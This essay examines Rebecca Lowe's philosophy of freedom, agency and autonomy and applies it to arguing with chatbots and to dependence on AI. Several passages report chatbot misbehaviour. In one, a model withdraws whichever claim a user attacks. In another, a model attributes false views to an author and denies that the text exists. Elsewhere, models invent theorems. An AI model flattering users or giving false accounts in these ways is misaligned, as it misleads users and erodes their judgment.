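# Rebecca Lowe on AI, Human Agency and Autonomy

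## Who Rebecca Lowe is and what Lowe means by freedom

Rebecca Lowe is a British political philosopher who writes about freedom, rights and equality. She is Philosophy Senior Research Fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. According to her AdamSmithWorks biography, she also has a Substack newsletter called "the ends don't justify the means" and a podcast called Working Definition, and is working on two books. In *Freedom in Utopia*, she takes utopia to mean the best possible society and asks how free people would be in it. The programme for Interintellect's 2025 discussion series on the book includes questions about who holds power there, whether it has prisons and private property, and whether people can say and wear what they want. The other book, *Speaking Freely*, is about free speech.

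Lowe worked in politics before she turned to academic philosophy. She stood for the Conservatives in the City of Durham in 2015 and later became founding director of FREER, a think tank for social and economic liberalism. As she told Bhattacharya in *An interview with Rebecca Lowe*, she then began a doctorate on John Locke's arguments for private property. She calls herself a classical liberal, and she developed her ideas about freedom largely to address questions about states, laws and speech. She has also written about discussing philosophy with ChatGPT, in a post that Daily Nous covered in *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024). Whether her account of freedom is useful to people who rely on chatbots (conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude) depends on the difference between two words that people often use interchangeably.

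Agency is the capacity to act effectively towards one's own ends. Autonomy is self-direction, which means choosing one's ends and judgments for reasons one recognises as one's own. The same tool can increase a person's agency and reduce their autonomy. Suppose a man wants to run a half marathon and downloads a training app. The app plans his runs, meals and sleep, and he finishes faster than he could have alone. It has increased his agency without reducing his autonomy, because the goal was his. Then the app proposes a full marathon, a target weight and a diet, and he accepts each because it appears on the screen. After a year he could reach almost any fitness goal, but he no longer sets his own.

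Lowe talks mostly of agency and acting freely. In *How Definitions Change Debates* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Great Antidote, she told Juliette Sellgren that agency is a basic and morally important human capacity. Someone in a coma cannot exercise it, and children have less control over some of their actions. She also thinks everyone has the capacity for good judgment, though people have to practise to get better at it.

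### Negative freedom, positive freedom and the missing agent

Philosophers often divide ideas of freedom into negative and positive, a distinction Isaiah Berlin made famous. Negative freedom is the absence of interference by others. Positive freedom is the capacity or means to direct one's own life. A woman who cannot read, in a country without censorship, has complete negative freedom to read but almost no positive freedom to do so. In negative theories, the source of an obstacle also matters. *Gruesome Freedom*, a paper on the limits of such theories, notes that they focus mainly on constraints created by other people's choices.

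Lowe thinks this division is often unhelpful. Many on her own side of politics define freedom as non-coercion or non-aggression, and republican theorists, who worry about living under someone else's power, define it as non-domination. She cares about all of these, but objects that the definitions leave out the person for whom freedom matters. She told Sellgren that it makes little sense to call Belgium free or unfree, since a country is not the kind of thing that acts freely. People mean that Belgian laws do or don't leave Belgians able to act freely. Similarly, nobody can coerce a stone, because coercion is a wrong only against something that could have acted freely. Defining freedom as the absence of coercion therefore leaves out why coercion is bad.

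Lowe draws here on the philosopher Gerald MacCallum, who argued that claims about freedom share a single form: an agent is free, or not free, *from* some constraint *to* do, be or have something. Negative and positive freedom then seem less opposed. For example, freedom from censorship and freedom to publish are two parts of one statement about a journalist. Lowe thinks Berlin was making a fairly specific point about the intentions behind government action, and that later writers have oversimplified it.

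### Acting of one's own accord

Lowe defines being free as being able to do things "of your own accord". Following Locke, she says that people can reason about what to do, deliberate, choose, and then act on the choice, and that doing this is acting of one's own accord. The deliberation need not take long. Sellgren suggested that two seconds might be enough to decide whether a lion is about to jump. Lowe's definition includes both autonomy and agency, since reasoning and choosing belong to autonomy, and carrying out the choice, which the runner with the app still does very well, belongs to agency.

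Lowe refines her definition of freedom by looking at ways a person can lack it, using speech as her example. First, the person may lack the capacity to speak. Someone with a broken jaw cannot utter words, and if an evil demon controls someone's every word, that person does not determine what they say. Second, a person may have the capacity but no opportunity to use it, as when they are alone in a forest, or want to talk to a friend abroad and have no phone. Third, a person may have both capacity and opportunity but keep quiet because speaking would have some bad consequence. Coercion mostly belongs in this third group. Lowe described the scheme as "not very exhaustive", but it is broader than a strictly negative theory would allow, because it counts a broken jaw as a loss of freedom even if nobody broke it.

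Coercion differs from the other failures in requiring a victim who could do otherwise. If a gunman orders Lowe to say that economics is greater than philosophy, she can still refuse, and the threat would be pointless if she couldn't. She gives in because she expects him to shoot, so he works through her deliberation, whereas the demon bypasses it. Lowe readily grants that the gunman makes her unfree in an important sense, but it is a different sense from the broken jaw.

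This leaves the line between coercion and ordinary choice somewhat unclear, because many free choices involve expected downsides. Few people would say that an employee who stays silent in a meeting to avoid looking foolish has been coerced. A natural fix is to say that coercion requires someone else to create the downside in order to steer the decision, but Lowe did not say this to Sellgren, nor did she say how serious the downside has to be.

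She was firmer on the difference between freedom and desire. Lowe wants a doughnut almost every time she sees one, but she often decides against it because she also doesn't want to get fat. She turns it down freely, though she is not doing what she most immediately wants. If the demon made her say "I want the donut" on a day when she had decided to refuse, the words would match a real desire, but they wouldn't be free speech because she hadn't decided to say them. Giving people what they want, however accurately, is therefore not the same as making them freer. Lowe's example was about doughnuts, but the point also applies to any product that works by predicting desires.

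### The disagreement with Tyler Cowen

In August 2025 Lowe discussed freedom with Tyler Cowen, an economist and a colleague at Mercatus. In the excerpts Cowen posted in Marginal Revolution's *Philosophy of freedom podcast with philosopher Rebecca Lowe*, he accepts that there are many notions of freedom, perhaps 57. He holds that negative and positive freedom are by far the most important because they are the two that people can at least try to build into political systems, and he thinks a society that handles both reasonably well has probably succeeded. The economist Amartya Sen is interested in what a person would choose when the choice affects nobody else, but Cowen considers this an insignificant part of liberty.

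Lowe replied that what Cowen calls positive freedom may really be an agent-focused framing, and repeated her worry that negative definitions avoid "centring the person". By the end, they had traced their disagreement to the role of metaphysics. Cowen suggested that they would defend roughly the same free societies, but that Lowe would base her defence on a metaphysics of freedom (an account of what acting freely fundamentally is), while he would use as little metaphysics as possible. Lowe answered "This is my life!" to the charge that she was dragging metaphysics in.

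Cowen's simpler account is attractive for someone drafting a constitution, but it is less help with the runner. Nobody interfered with him, and the app gave him more means than he had before, so we would find nothing wrong if we checked only for interference. His choice between a marathon and some other way of spending the year is also close to the kind of self-regarding choice that Cowen sets aside. If we ask Lowe's question, whether he is acting of his own accord, we can at least notice that something may have changed. Neither Cowen nor Lowe applies these ideas to this case in the excerpts, and Lowe's definition does not settle it, because the man agreed to each suggestion and agreeing is a choice.

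### Freedom has value even when the act is bad

Lowe holds that it is always valuable to do something freely. She deliberately chose an unpleasant example to illustrate this. If someone freely tortures a cat, she thinks there is value in the person's having acted freely, but she does not say that this makes the torture any better. She argues that acting freely and the thing done should be assessed separately, and that a judgment about the first implies nothing about the second.

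Many people will be inclined to disagree, because a torturer who acts freely seems worse than one who acts under threat. A critic could say that freedom's value depends on what people do with it. Lowe can agree that the free torturer is more to blame, since blame attaches to people and their choices, and still maintain that the capacity the torturer used was valuable. The critic's stronger point is that she has shown only that the value of freedom can be separate from the value of how it is used. This distinction makes her position consistent, but it gives someone who sees nothing good in freely torturing a cat no new reason to change their mind.

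The claim fits with the rest of her thinking. She told Ben Yeoh in *Rebecca Lowe* (2025), a podcast interview, that even the best possible society would leave people free to choose to do bad things, and would need ways of responding when they did. She also said that theories of value "massively underrate freedom", and that the point of *Freedom in Utopia* is to find freedom's proper place in a theory of the good.

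### Against consequentialism

The title of Lowe's newsletter is a rejection of consequentialism, the moral theory that whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes. Suikkanen writes in *Consequentialist Options* that, in the traditional version, an action is right if and only if no other action in the circumstances would have better consequences. He also reports the familiar objection that this leaves people too little freedom to choose. On this version, if one way of spending an evening would do slightly more good than any other, all the others are wrong. Suikkanen thinks consequentialists can allow people more freedom than that.

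Lowe's main objection to consequentialist reasoning is that it permits morally repugnant acts and sometimes even requires them. She told Yeoh this after he asked about health budgets, where by his rough figures it may cost half a million pounds to save a premature baby and twenty or thirty thousand to give a diabetic a year of life. Lowe accepted that scarce resources force hard decisions and that somebody has to work out the costs. She would start from how urgently each patient needs help. But she rejected the further claim that a person of 86 has less moral value than a person of 17, or a fetus with Down syndrome less than one without. She admitted that she had no good answer to the allocation problem, which is a real gap because health services have to use some method.

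She also holds, following the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, that nobody can be "a little bit of a consequentialist". Yeoh mentioned that Cowen describes himself as two-thirds utilitarian, which on Lowe's view is incoherent. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the theory that only outcomes make acts right. A consequentialist cannot add that rights sometimes override outcomes without contradicting the theory. Someone who weighs outcomes on health spending and rights on free speech already believes that something besides outcomes matters, so is not a consequentialist on either subject.

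This seems correct as a point about the theory, but it settles less than it appears to, because Cowen could drop the label and still give outcomes two-thirds of the weight. Lowe doesn't ignore outcomes either. She says consequentialists "don't get a monopoly on the endpoints", since she and a consequentialist can agree that it is wrong to enjoy killing a mosquito but disagree about why.

### Who can know what a good life is

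When Yeoh asked for advice near the end of the interview, Lowe told listeners to examine closely the norms they follow without thinking. She said there are many ways to live a good life, and each person has to work out their own, "because you're the only person who can have any epistemic access to that" (that is, the only person in a position to know it). She suggested that listeners go through what they do in a day and ask what they would rather be doing.

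Read literally, the claim is stronger than Lowe's other views allow. She thinks there are objective facts about good lives, and she told Yeoh that a murderer would struggle to claim a good life, which other people can know. She also thinks adults should decide most of what children learn. A more defensible interpretation is that others can rule out some lives, but only the person living a life can tell which of the many remaining good ones is theirs. This also leaves room for advice, since people can talk to others and still work things out for themselves.

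### What follows for handing over a choice

Two of Lowe's claims together imply that better outcomes cannot by themselves justify handing a person's choice to someone else. The first is that acting freely is valuable whatever comes of it, so a person loses something when another party decides, even if the result improves. The second is that rightness does not depend only on outcomes, so a better result is not enough to make the handover right. Lowe does not make this argument in these interviews; it is an inference from her general views. She comes closest when she tells Yeoh that moving tax and spending decisions to local people in England would bring better results, but that they also have a right to decide about the things around them, which central government has taken away.

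The inference needs both claims. Daniel McKay (2026), a philosopher at the University of Canterbury, defends a form of consequentialism in which people should weigh and promote freedom itself. Someone with this kind of view can value freedom as highly as Lowe does and still approve of giving up one choice to gain more freedom elsewhere.

Her claim about epistemic access supports a separate, weaker argument. If only I can know what a good life for me would be, anyone who chooses on my behalf will probably choose badly. Because this argument depends on the results of the choice, it wouldn't apply to an adviser, human or AI, who really did know better, but the argument from the value of acting freely still would.

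Delegation is compatible with Lowe's account. A diner who is tired of menus and asks a friend to order has made that choice of her own accord. The runner's case is harder because each suggestion was easy to accept and he never decided to let the app choose his goals.

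## The case that AI can strengthen a person's thinking

Unlike the runner, who wanted a plan to follow, Lowe wanted an AI she could argue with. In December 2024 she wrote a Substack post about discussing philosophy with o1, an OpenAI model that spent time working through a problem before it answered. Marginal Revolution's *Why you should be talking with gpt about philosophy* (2024) excerpts the post, which describes her conversations with o1 about Zeno's paradoxes, causality and humour, among other topics. She also tried to get it to persuade her to become an aesthetic expressivist, roughly someone who thinks that calling a painting beautiful expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact.

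### What Lowe claimed for o1

Lowe's claim that Gpt, as she calls it, "could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic" drew the most attention. She added that many of her discussions with professional philosophers had been much less philosophical than her chats with Gpt, and many others much more so. In the passages Daily Nous quoted, she compares these chats to talking with a smart philosopher at a conference or a friend's house.

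She also admitted that o1 made mistakes and could contradict itself more than once in a few lines. She wrote that "there's no way I'd trust Gpt for important exegetical purposes", meaning she wouldn't rely on o1 to settle what a philosopher meant, for example in a disputed passage of Locke. According to one of her critics, she said she wouldn't trust the secondary literature for that either.

These faults would ruin a reference book, but they do less harm in an argument, because a false claim can still be useful to someone who has to work out what is wrong with it.

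### Three pieces of advice

Lowe advises readers to talk to the chatbot as an equal and ask for its views instead of a summary. To go deeper, she suggests having it speak for a particular philosopher or position, then argue back as itself, as the user and as other people. She also advises readers to challenge it when it goes wrong. She offers this advice as a way to have better conversations, but it also leaves the user with reasoning to do.

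Suppose Anna's friend promised to help her move house and never turned up. Anna resents him. But she has been reading about determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything people do, and she wonders whether resentment makes sense if he couldn't have acted otherwise. She asks a chatbot whether it thinks she should resent him, rather than asking it to summarize what philosophers think about resentment. It answers that she should, because he could have kept his promise and chose not to. Anna now has a claim she can dispute, and she objects that his choice had causes too, some from before he was born.

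Next Anna asks the chatbot to reply as P.F. Strawson, whose essay *Freedom and Resentment* defends such feelings against determinism. (Lowe had o1 play Strawson answering her own objections to the essay.) The chatbot argues that we stop resenting people when we learn that they were pushed or didn't know what they were doing, because then they showed us no ill will. Determinism wouldn't show that Anna's friend showed her no ill will. The chatbot adds that if causes rule out resentment, they also rule out gratitude. Anna is grateful to another friend, who did come and carried boxes all day. So she must either give up her gratitude or explain why causes excuse the first friend but don't rule out gratitude to the second.

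Then she notices that the chatbot has contradicted itself. It first defended her resentment by saying that her friend could have acted otherwise, but now, speaking as itself again, it agrees with Strawson that this doesn't matter. When she points this out, it withdraws the first claim, but she still has to decide whether that was the right one to withdraw.

Lowe counts this readiness to accept criticism as a merit, "something we could all learn from!" She pushed back so hard that she later regretted bullying the chatbot. But its readiness to concede is also a weakness in her method. If the chatbot would have withdrawn whichever claim Anna attacked, its agreement doesn't show whether her objection was any good. A Daily Nous commenter who had argued at length with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, complained that it often called the same person right and wrong at once.

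Asking a chatbot to play Strawson is also in tension with Lowe's warning about exegesis, because playing him requires interpreting him. Anna can test the replies as arguments, but she will have to read the essay to learn what Strawson thought. Lowe's own favourite conversation partly avoids the problem. She had the chatbot argue against itself, and against its conception of her, as two versions of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. One was the real Nozick, who died in 2002, and the other was an imaginary Nozick who was still alive and had become "a hardcore democrat". They discussed catastrophic moral horror, Nozick's phrase for disasters so terrible that preventing them might justify violating someone's rights. The imaginary Nozick had written nothing that the chatbot could misinterpret, so Lowe could assess only his arguments.

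### Willing to do the work

In February 2025 Yeoh asked Lowe whether ChatGPT is a good philosopher. She said yes, but wanted to define the terms. She thinks some people use "philosopher" so narrowly that it covers only a handful of specialists at three American universities, while others use it so broadly that it covers everyone. She prefers a definition in between, in which doing philosophy means taking a certain kind of approach to thinking about things, perhaps within a certain set of questions. A chatbot can meet that definition fairly easily, because the definition is about method and doesn't require consciousness or a university post.

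Lowe was most confident about ChatGPT as a tool or resource. She said people can benefit massively from it if they are interested in philosophy and "willing to put in the philosophical work". Yeoh said he does something similar when he asks the chatbot what the utilitarian Peter Singer would think, then has the angry conversation he couldn't have with Singer in person.

The condition matters a great deal, because two people can use the same chatbot on the same question and one can finish with better reasons for her own view while the other finishes with a view he has copied. The first has gained in autonomy, since she can recognise the reasons as hers. Lowe told Sellgren that people get better at judgment by practising it, and an argument with a chatbot is a chance to practise. Lowe does not connect these two claims in either interview, but together they make a good case for her way of using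 AI. But the condition also makes the benefit hard to disprove. If someone tries it for a month and learns nothing, a defender can always reply that they didn't work hard enough.

### The objections at Daily Nous

Commenters on Daily Nous criticized Lowe's post. One of them, David, who had worked on training models to reason at graduate level, thought the PhD claim didn't fit her own description of o1. He hoped universities weren't giving doctorates to people who contradict themselves every few lines and need someone else to notice. Another, "Not (yet) convinced", made the same point about exegesis, since readers should be able to trust a thesis to explain the views it discusses.

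Both objections seem right. The philosopher Nicolas Delon defended Lowe, saying the PhD line was a passing comment in a nuanced post. He took it to refer to the reasoning that a competent user can draw out of the model, and pointed out that the median graduate student doesn't write a dissertation unaided either. His reading makes the claim more plausible, but it gives much of the credit to the user.

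A supporter of Lowe's soon gave the commenters an example to argue over, a ChatGPT transcript about the metaphysics of her father, E.J. Lowe. He divided what exists into four categories: individual things such as an apple, the kinds they belong to, general attributes such as redness, and "modes", such as this apple's particular redness. The transcript included an objection that the categories depend on one another in a circle. David checked the dependences it listed and found that they ran in a straight line: attributes depended on modes, modes on individual things, and individual things on kinds, with no dependence listed for kinds.

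The supporter gave David's criticism to ChatGPT, which revised its answer. The commenter "Not (yet) convinced" found new mistakes in the revision and thought the chatbot might eventually produce something coherent with enough correction, but that "any value is really coming from me".

This is a more serious problem for Lowe than the argument about doctorates. She has a PhD and grew up with two philosophers for parents in a house full of philosophy books, so she is well placed to notice when an argument is wrongly called circular. A beginner could easily miss the mistake and come away believing the objection. One commenter, while marking final exams, found that students had credited an author with views that the first sentence of the author's text explicitly rejected. The commenter traced the error to ChatGPT, which also denied that the text existed.

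Pushing back therefore works best for people who already know the subject, though beginners who pay attention can still catch a plain contradiction, as Anna did. *Stop gatekeeping philosophy*, an essay in favour of using AI as a source of new ideas, argues that there is no reason to treat people as lacking potential just because many fail to live up to it. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to keep beginners away from chatbots, but it doesn't help beginners spot a bad answer.

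Ben Levinstein, another philosopher, had set up a committee of models to write a philosophy paper by themselves, with some drafting and others criticising. When he used o1, the project went "more and more off the rails", with the models building technical frameworks that made no sense and inventing theorems. He banned technical topics and switched to Claude. His experience counts against the idea that o1 could have earned a doctorate, but it fits Lowe's condition quite well, since the committee had no human doing the philosophical work that she asks of the user.

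### Lowe's reply and the price of a subscription

Lowe held her view just as strongly when she spoke to Yeoh two months later. She said that the philosophers who objected probably hadn't read her piece or tried the later, more expensive version of the model. She remembered the price as 200 pounds or 200 dollars, and thought it easy to justify for anyone who could afford it. She compared refusing to buy it to turning down an offer of eternal life for half your possessions because you were saving up for something important. She accepted that the argument was slightly circular, since people who haven't tried the model can't yet know what it is worth to them.

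Lowe was only partly right about her critics. David complained that o1 wasn't free and that she had shared a single screenshot. But Levinstein had used o1, and Rob Hughes, who thought the whole thing a waste of time, paid $20 to test it. He asked how to get exactly four litres of water using a tap, a four-litre jug and a five-litre jug. The model filled the larger jug and poured from it into the smaller one, when it could have filled the smaller one from the tap. Hughes thought the question's similarity to a well-known puzzle had misled the model. Another commenter reasonably asked what this had to do with Lowe's post, which was about ordinary philosophical questions, not trick ones.

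The argument about price also depends on the user doing the thinking. For someone who will argue with the chatbot most evenings, 200 dollars may be cheap compared with a university course, but someone who wants finished answers might pay the same and get no practice.

### Blogs and the universities' monopoly

People need universities less if a subscription can buy them a decent discussion partner. In *Reading, Writing, and Thinking about Freedom*, a later interview with Céline Leboeuf, Lowe says she assumes that AI will break down the universities' monopoly on producing "academic goods", and that blog posts will then become much more central to philosophy. She welcomes this, and has no interest in publishing in philosophy journals at the moment because she finds the general set-up "morally and intellectually lacking".

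Lowe doesn't list the goods she has in mind, but discussion and criticism of drafts are obvious candidates. Someone with no supervisor or colleagues can now get a version of both at home. A reader of the interview added that blog posts get responses in days, while a journal takes 18 to 24 months.

AI has made academic writing easier to produce. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals, and he also mentions AI-written referee reports (*Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, 2026). It is less clear that blogs will benefit. Journals select articles as well as publishing them, and selection becomes more useful when anyone can generate a paper in an afternoon. AI-generated writing can flood Substack too, where readers will probably stick to writers they already trust. That would favor Lowe,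 who has a readership, over an unknown philosopher with a good argument.

Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, predicts that philosophy will become capital-intensive, with AI systems driving a significant portion of the research, and he endorses the change. If he is right, universities could lose their monopoly to whoever can pay for the most computing. A blogger with a chatbot subscription would be better off than before, but still far behind those with the most computing.

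### What the models of 2026 can do

*Doctor gpt* (2024), a blog post that calls Lowe's PhD claim ridiculous, also complains more generally that whenever critics find a fault in a model, its defenders can tell them to try the next version. This reply is irritating, but new versions do come out, and the evidence about o1 is now out of date.

By 2026 peer-reviewed journals had published AI-written philosophy articles, and one journal had knowingly published an article written largely by AI. Announcing a new annual conference and volume, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins, said current systems could "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", meaning write one from a single request (Weinberg 2026, *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*). "Superficially" is an important qualifier, and Strohmaier also considers many of the AI-generated papers that journals receive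 to be of dubious quality. Still, peer review is a demanding test for a doctoral student's work, and some AI work now passes it. Lowe's claim was too strong for o1, but it is no longer extravagant for the best systems.

Coding agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, may also be a better place than chatbots to look for evidence that AI can strengthen a person's thinking. Philosophy of Computing's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* urges philosophers who write about AI to try them. According to the newsletter, a project that fails with one model can suddenly become feasible with the next, and agents that couldn't coordinate can start working together smoothly. Levinstein's committee was an early attempt to get agents to work together.

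A newer attempt is Pensatura, an AI system for answering philosophical questions that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. It coordinates AI tasks that investigate sources, construct arguments and examine objections, and it saves the results so that later inquiries can challenge or extend them. Each argument must include its premises and show how they support the conclusion. Interpretations must stay linked to their sources and rival readings, and the system must distinguish what an author argued from later improvements. As Clay (2026) describes it in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Pensatura looks almost like a response to the complaints about o1. The working prototype, which for now handles questions about AI research, also uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to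 judge whether the premises are true and whether the formal version captures the original argument.

Many philosophers remain unconvinced that any of this is real philosophical thinking. Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years, interviewing them and having them assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As the participants became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical, according to Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*. They may have been changing their standards to exclude AI, or they may have learned through experience what was missing. A study of 16 people is too small to establish which. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that human experts think "differently and better than LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind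 chatbots). A commenter under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) disputed both that they think differently and that they think better.

A good objection is useful whether or not a mind produced it, so someone who wants to reason better doesn't need to settle this dispute. The purpose of the system matters more. Clay wants Pensatura to provide "philosophy on demand", quickly enough to inform consequential decisions. A decision-maker in a hurry wants a sound judgment, whereas Lowe wants a long argument, and a system can become much better at providing judgments without giving anyone more practice at arguing. Anna caught the chatbot in a contradiction, but a more reliable model would give her fewer mistakes to find and less reason to look for them. She would then have to want to do the work for its own sake.

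## Dependence on AI and what a good life alongside it requires

Anna kept arguing because she wanted to know whether her resentment was fair. On a busier evening she might have accepted the chatbot's first answer and gone to bed. Doing that once would do her little harm, but critics of dependence on AI worry that people will do it every evening until they can no longer argue back. Lowe says a good deal about what people owe themselves and how they should examine their lives, and much of it bears on this worry. But she does not discuss dependence on AI, or delegating decisions to it, in her interview with Yeoh or in the passages of her post that Daily Nous quoted.

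### When help becomes a substitute

The Cosmos Institute runs fellowships for people building AI. Its essay *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* grades technologies by how much judgment they leave to the user. The mildest technologies augment people by extending what they can already do, or configure their choices by arranging the options. A technology simulates judgment when it offers answers for the user to choose among, and replaces judgment when it makes the decision and carries it out. A chatbot that drafts a contract simulates a lawyer's judgment, while an agent that also sends the contract replaces that judgment unless someone checks the draft.

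On this account, replacement is the worst of these because people learn to deliberate by deliberating and then living with the results. Simulation leaves the decision with the user but still weakens the practice of deliberating, since picking from a list of plausible answers is easier than working one out.

The distinction is hard to apply to the runner. His app only made suggestions, so it never replaced his judgment, yet he ended up with goals he hadn't chosen. The essay allows for something similar when it says that a chatbot's answers can amount to replacement, depending on how much users scrutinize them. So what people do with an answer matters at least as much as the kind of technology that produced it. This is close to Lowe's condition that users be willing to do the philosophical work.

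In *Offloading Ourselves*, the 2026 founding document of the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics, Boyd explains why people might stop scrutinizing. Each time they are busy or tired, using AI seems well worth it, and they see the harm only later. The writer Meghan O'Rourke, who has a chronic illness, found at first that ChatGPT restored her sense of agency by doing tasks she lacked the energy for. She uploaded her books so that it could imitate her style, and eventually felt as if a ghost "had colonized my brain". In the terms used here, she gained agency and then began to doubt her autonomy.

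Boyd also reports cases that went well. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame, had ChatGPT write practice problems in a format her screen reader could read. Using AI this way led her to do more thinking, and she succeeded in science and maths courses that had been almost inaccessible to her.

Anthropic researchers tried to measure how common the bad cases are by examining 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot's influence could compromise a user's own judgment. Boyd gives the rate as one in every few thousand conversations for severe cases and about one in 60 for mild ones. These are rates of potential harm, and most conversations are presumably not very personal. Still, someone who has several conversations a day will have 60 in a few weeks.

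In August 2026 Daniel Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, complained that colleagues in well-staffed departments now prefer to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT". They often defend this by saying that if researchers found a cure for cancer, nobody would care how. Kaufman replies that philosophers have disagreed about every major question for millennia and will never accumulate agreed truths as the comparison requires. He thinks philosophy is more like literature, so it matters whose ideas they are, and that talking to other philosophers is an essential part of the work.

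One commenter objected that philosophy's record looks bad only because questions leave the field once people make real progress on them. For example, whether matter is made of atoms was once a philosophical question. This is a good point about progress, but Kaufman's complaint could still hold. As another commenter noted, even if philosophy accumulates truths, it may be valuable for philosophers to grasp them through their own work.

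Daniel Greco, commenting on Lowe's post at Daily Nous, described a use of AI that is harder to object to. While writing about a book, he uploaded it to GPT-4o with four or five paragraphs of his own reactions and asked for objections. The objections weren't good enough to use, but seeing his thoughts rephrased gave him another way to press his point. He compared the model to a diligent, uninspired colleague, and found that much better than talking to nobody. Kaufman was complaining about people with two dozen colleagues down the corridor, so he and Greco could both be right.

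### What the studies found

In the MIT Media Lab study *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, more than 50 people wrote SAT essays with ChatGPT, with Google search but no AI, or with no help at all. Researchers recorded their brain activity using EEG, which measures electrical signals at the scalp. Brain connectivity in the ChatGPT group differed from that in the other two groups. Headlines announced that AI was eroding critical thinking. Bruff, in *On the Sensibility of Cognitive Outsourcing*, concluded only that adults who get an artificial task and a chatbot will let the chatbot do it and save their energy for something else. His reading seems fair, because a difference in brain activity during an assisted task does not show that anyone would think less well the next day.

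A study of high-school students by Bastani and colleagues (2025) is more worrying because it tested them without the chatbot. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams they took without it. The practice scores measured the student and the chatbot together, so the exam scores are better evidence of what the students had learned. But the students were still learning a skill, and the result may not apply to adults who already have one.

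Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think the concern that relying on AI will make it harder to learn and keep skills is well grounded. They are less sure that cognitive offloading (handing a mental task to a tool) will erode basic cognitive abilities, because those abilities seem resistant to change. People who train on a cognitive task generally get better at that task but not at thinking in general, so a lack of practice may also have little effect on general ability. Someone who lets AI draft every letter may therefore become worse at writing letters without becoming less intelligent.

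### Is there a fixed amount of thinking to do?

Andy Masley, a blogger, thinks many people who worry about outsourcing thought make a mistake he calls the lump of cognition fallacy. He named it after the lump of labour fallacy, the idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so a machine doing some of it leaves less for people. Masley argues that thinking often leads to more things to think about, so people who hand over some of it can think about something else.

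He also allows for exceptions. He says it is bad to outsource thinking that builds tacit knowledge a person will need later, expresses care for someone, is a valuable experience in itself or is deceptive to fake. He says it is also bad when the problem is deadly important and the person doesn't fully trust whatever is solving it. Erik Johannes (2026) quotes these exceptions in *Outsourcing thinking*.

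Johannes agrees with most of the list but thinks it covers much more of daily life than Masley thinks. As a piano student he practised jazz improvisation and kept playing similar riffs. A tutor had him memorise existing tunes instead, until he absorbed their chord progressions and could build new phrases from them. Boring work can build knowledge in the same way, so people who hand it to AI may find the interesting work gets harder.

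A reader of Masley's post used the comparison with labour to argue against him. Machines have hugely increased how much physical work gets done, but people in developed countries now get hardly any exercise from their jobs and have had to take up sport to stay healthy. Similarly, the total amount of thinking could grow while a particular person got less practice at it. An unsigned reply, apparently Masley's own, concedes that people may be terrible judges of which painful mental work is worth doing. This is a large concession, because his list of exceptions is useful only to someone who can tell when one applies.

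### Courtesy to chatbots and duties to oneself

The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) describes outsourcing to AI as hollowing out faculties that people once thought they had a duty to cultivate. Lowe believes in duties of roughly this kind. She mentioned them after Yeoh said he was polite to ChatGPT. She is polite to it too, but she had once bullied it while trying to find out whether it was a consequentialist, and "felt morally dirty afterwards". She wasn't sure "bully" was the right word, since a chatbot probably has no moral status (it can't be wronged for its own sake), and nobody can be awful to a wall. Her concern was her own behaviour. She thinks it is good to practise being a good person, and that people have obligations to themselves to hold themselves in check and try to improve.

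Other people worry about harm to the chatbot itself. The Prindle Post (2025) reports that when Anthropic announced that Claude would end abusive conversations, Elon Musk remarked that "torturing AI is not okay". Lowe's argument has the advantage of not depending on whether AI can feel, but it is weaker if rudeness to a chatbot has no effect on how someone treats people. An actor can play a bully every night without becoming one, though Lowe really was trying to wear the chatbot down.

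Lowe's other views suggest a second reason for courtesy. She told Yeoh that a video game about abusing women would be disrespectful to women even though no real woman was involved. She also thinks eating lab-grown steak is disrespectful to cows because it simulates eating a cow. A chatbot simulates a person in conversation, so by the same reasoning bullying it might be disrespectful to people. Lowe did not draw this conclusion, and anyone who finds the steak argument far-fetched will probably find this one far-fetched too.

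Duties to oneself also face the old objection that a person could release herself from them whenever she liked. A lender can let a borrower off a debt, and someone who owes herself a duty seems to be both lender and borrower. Lowe didn't address this objection with Yeoh, and it is awkward for someone sceptical of anybody telling her what to do, "including myself". To answer it, she would have to explain why people cannot waive some of the duties they owe themselves. If she can, then the runner who lets his judgment lapse has failed himself, even if he is fit and happy and harms no one.

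### Unthinking norms and the value of novels

Lowe advises people to examine the norms they follow unthinkingly. This applies to new habits too, and asking a chatbot before thinking about a question can easily become an unthinking habit. Her own example was having children, which she thinks many people do just because they believe they should. She said that people who follow norms this way miss some fulfilment at best, and at worst do really bad things.

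Yeoh asked how anyone could notice such a habit without an outside prompt, and mentioned asking ChatGPT as one possibility. Lowe answered with her review of the day's activities, in which she would ask whether each one is good for the person and those around them, and whether it furthers basic values such as freedom and justice. Enjoying an activity isn't enough, because people sometimes enjoy bad things. A chatbot could help draw up the list, but someone who also let it decide which activities to keep would be in the same position as the runner.

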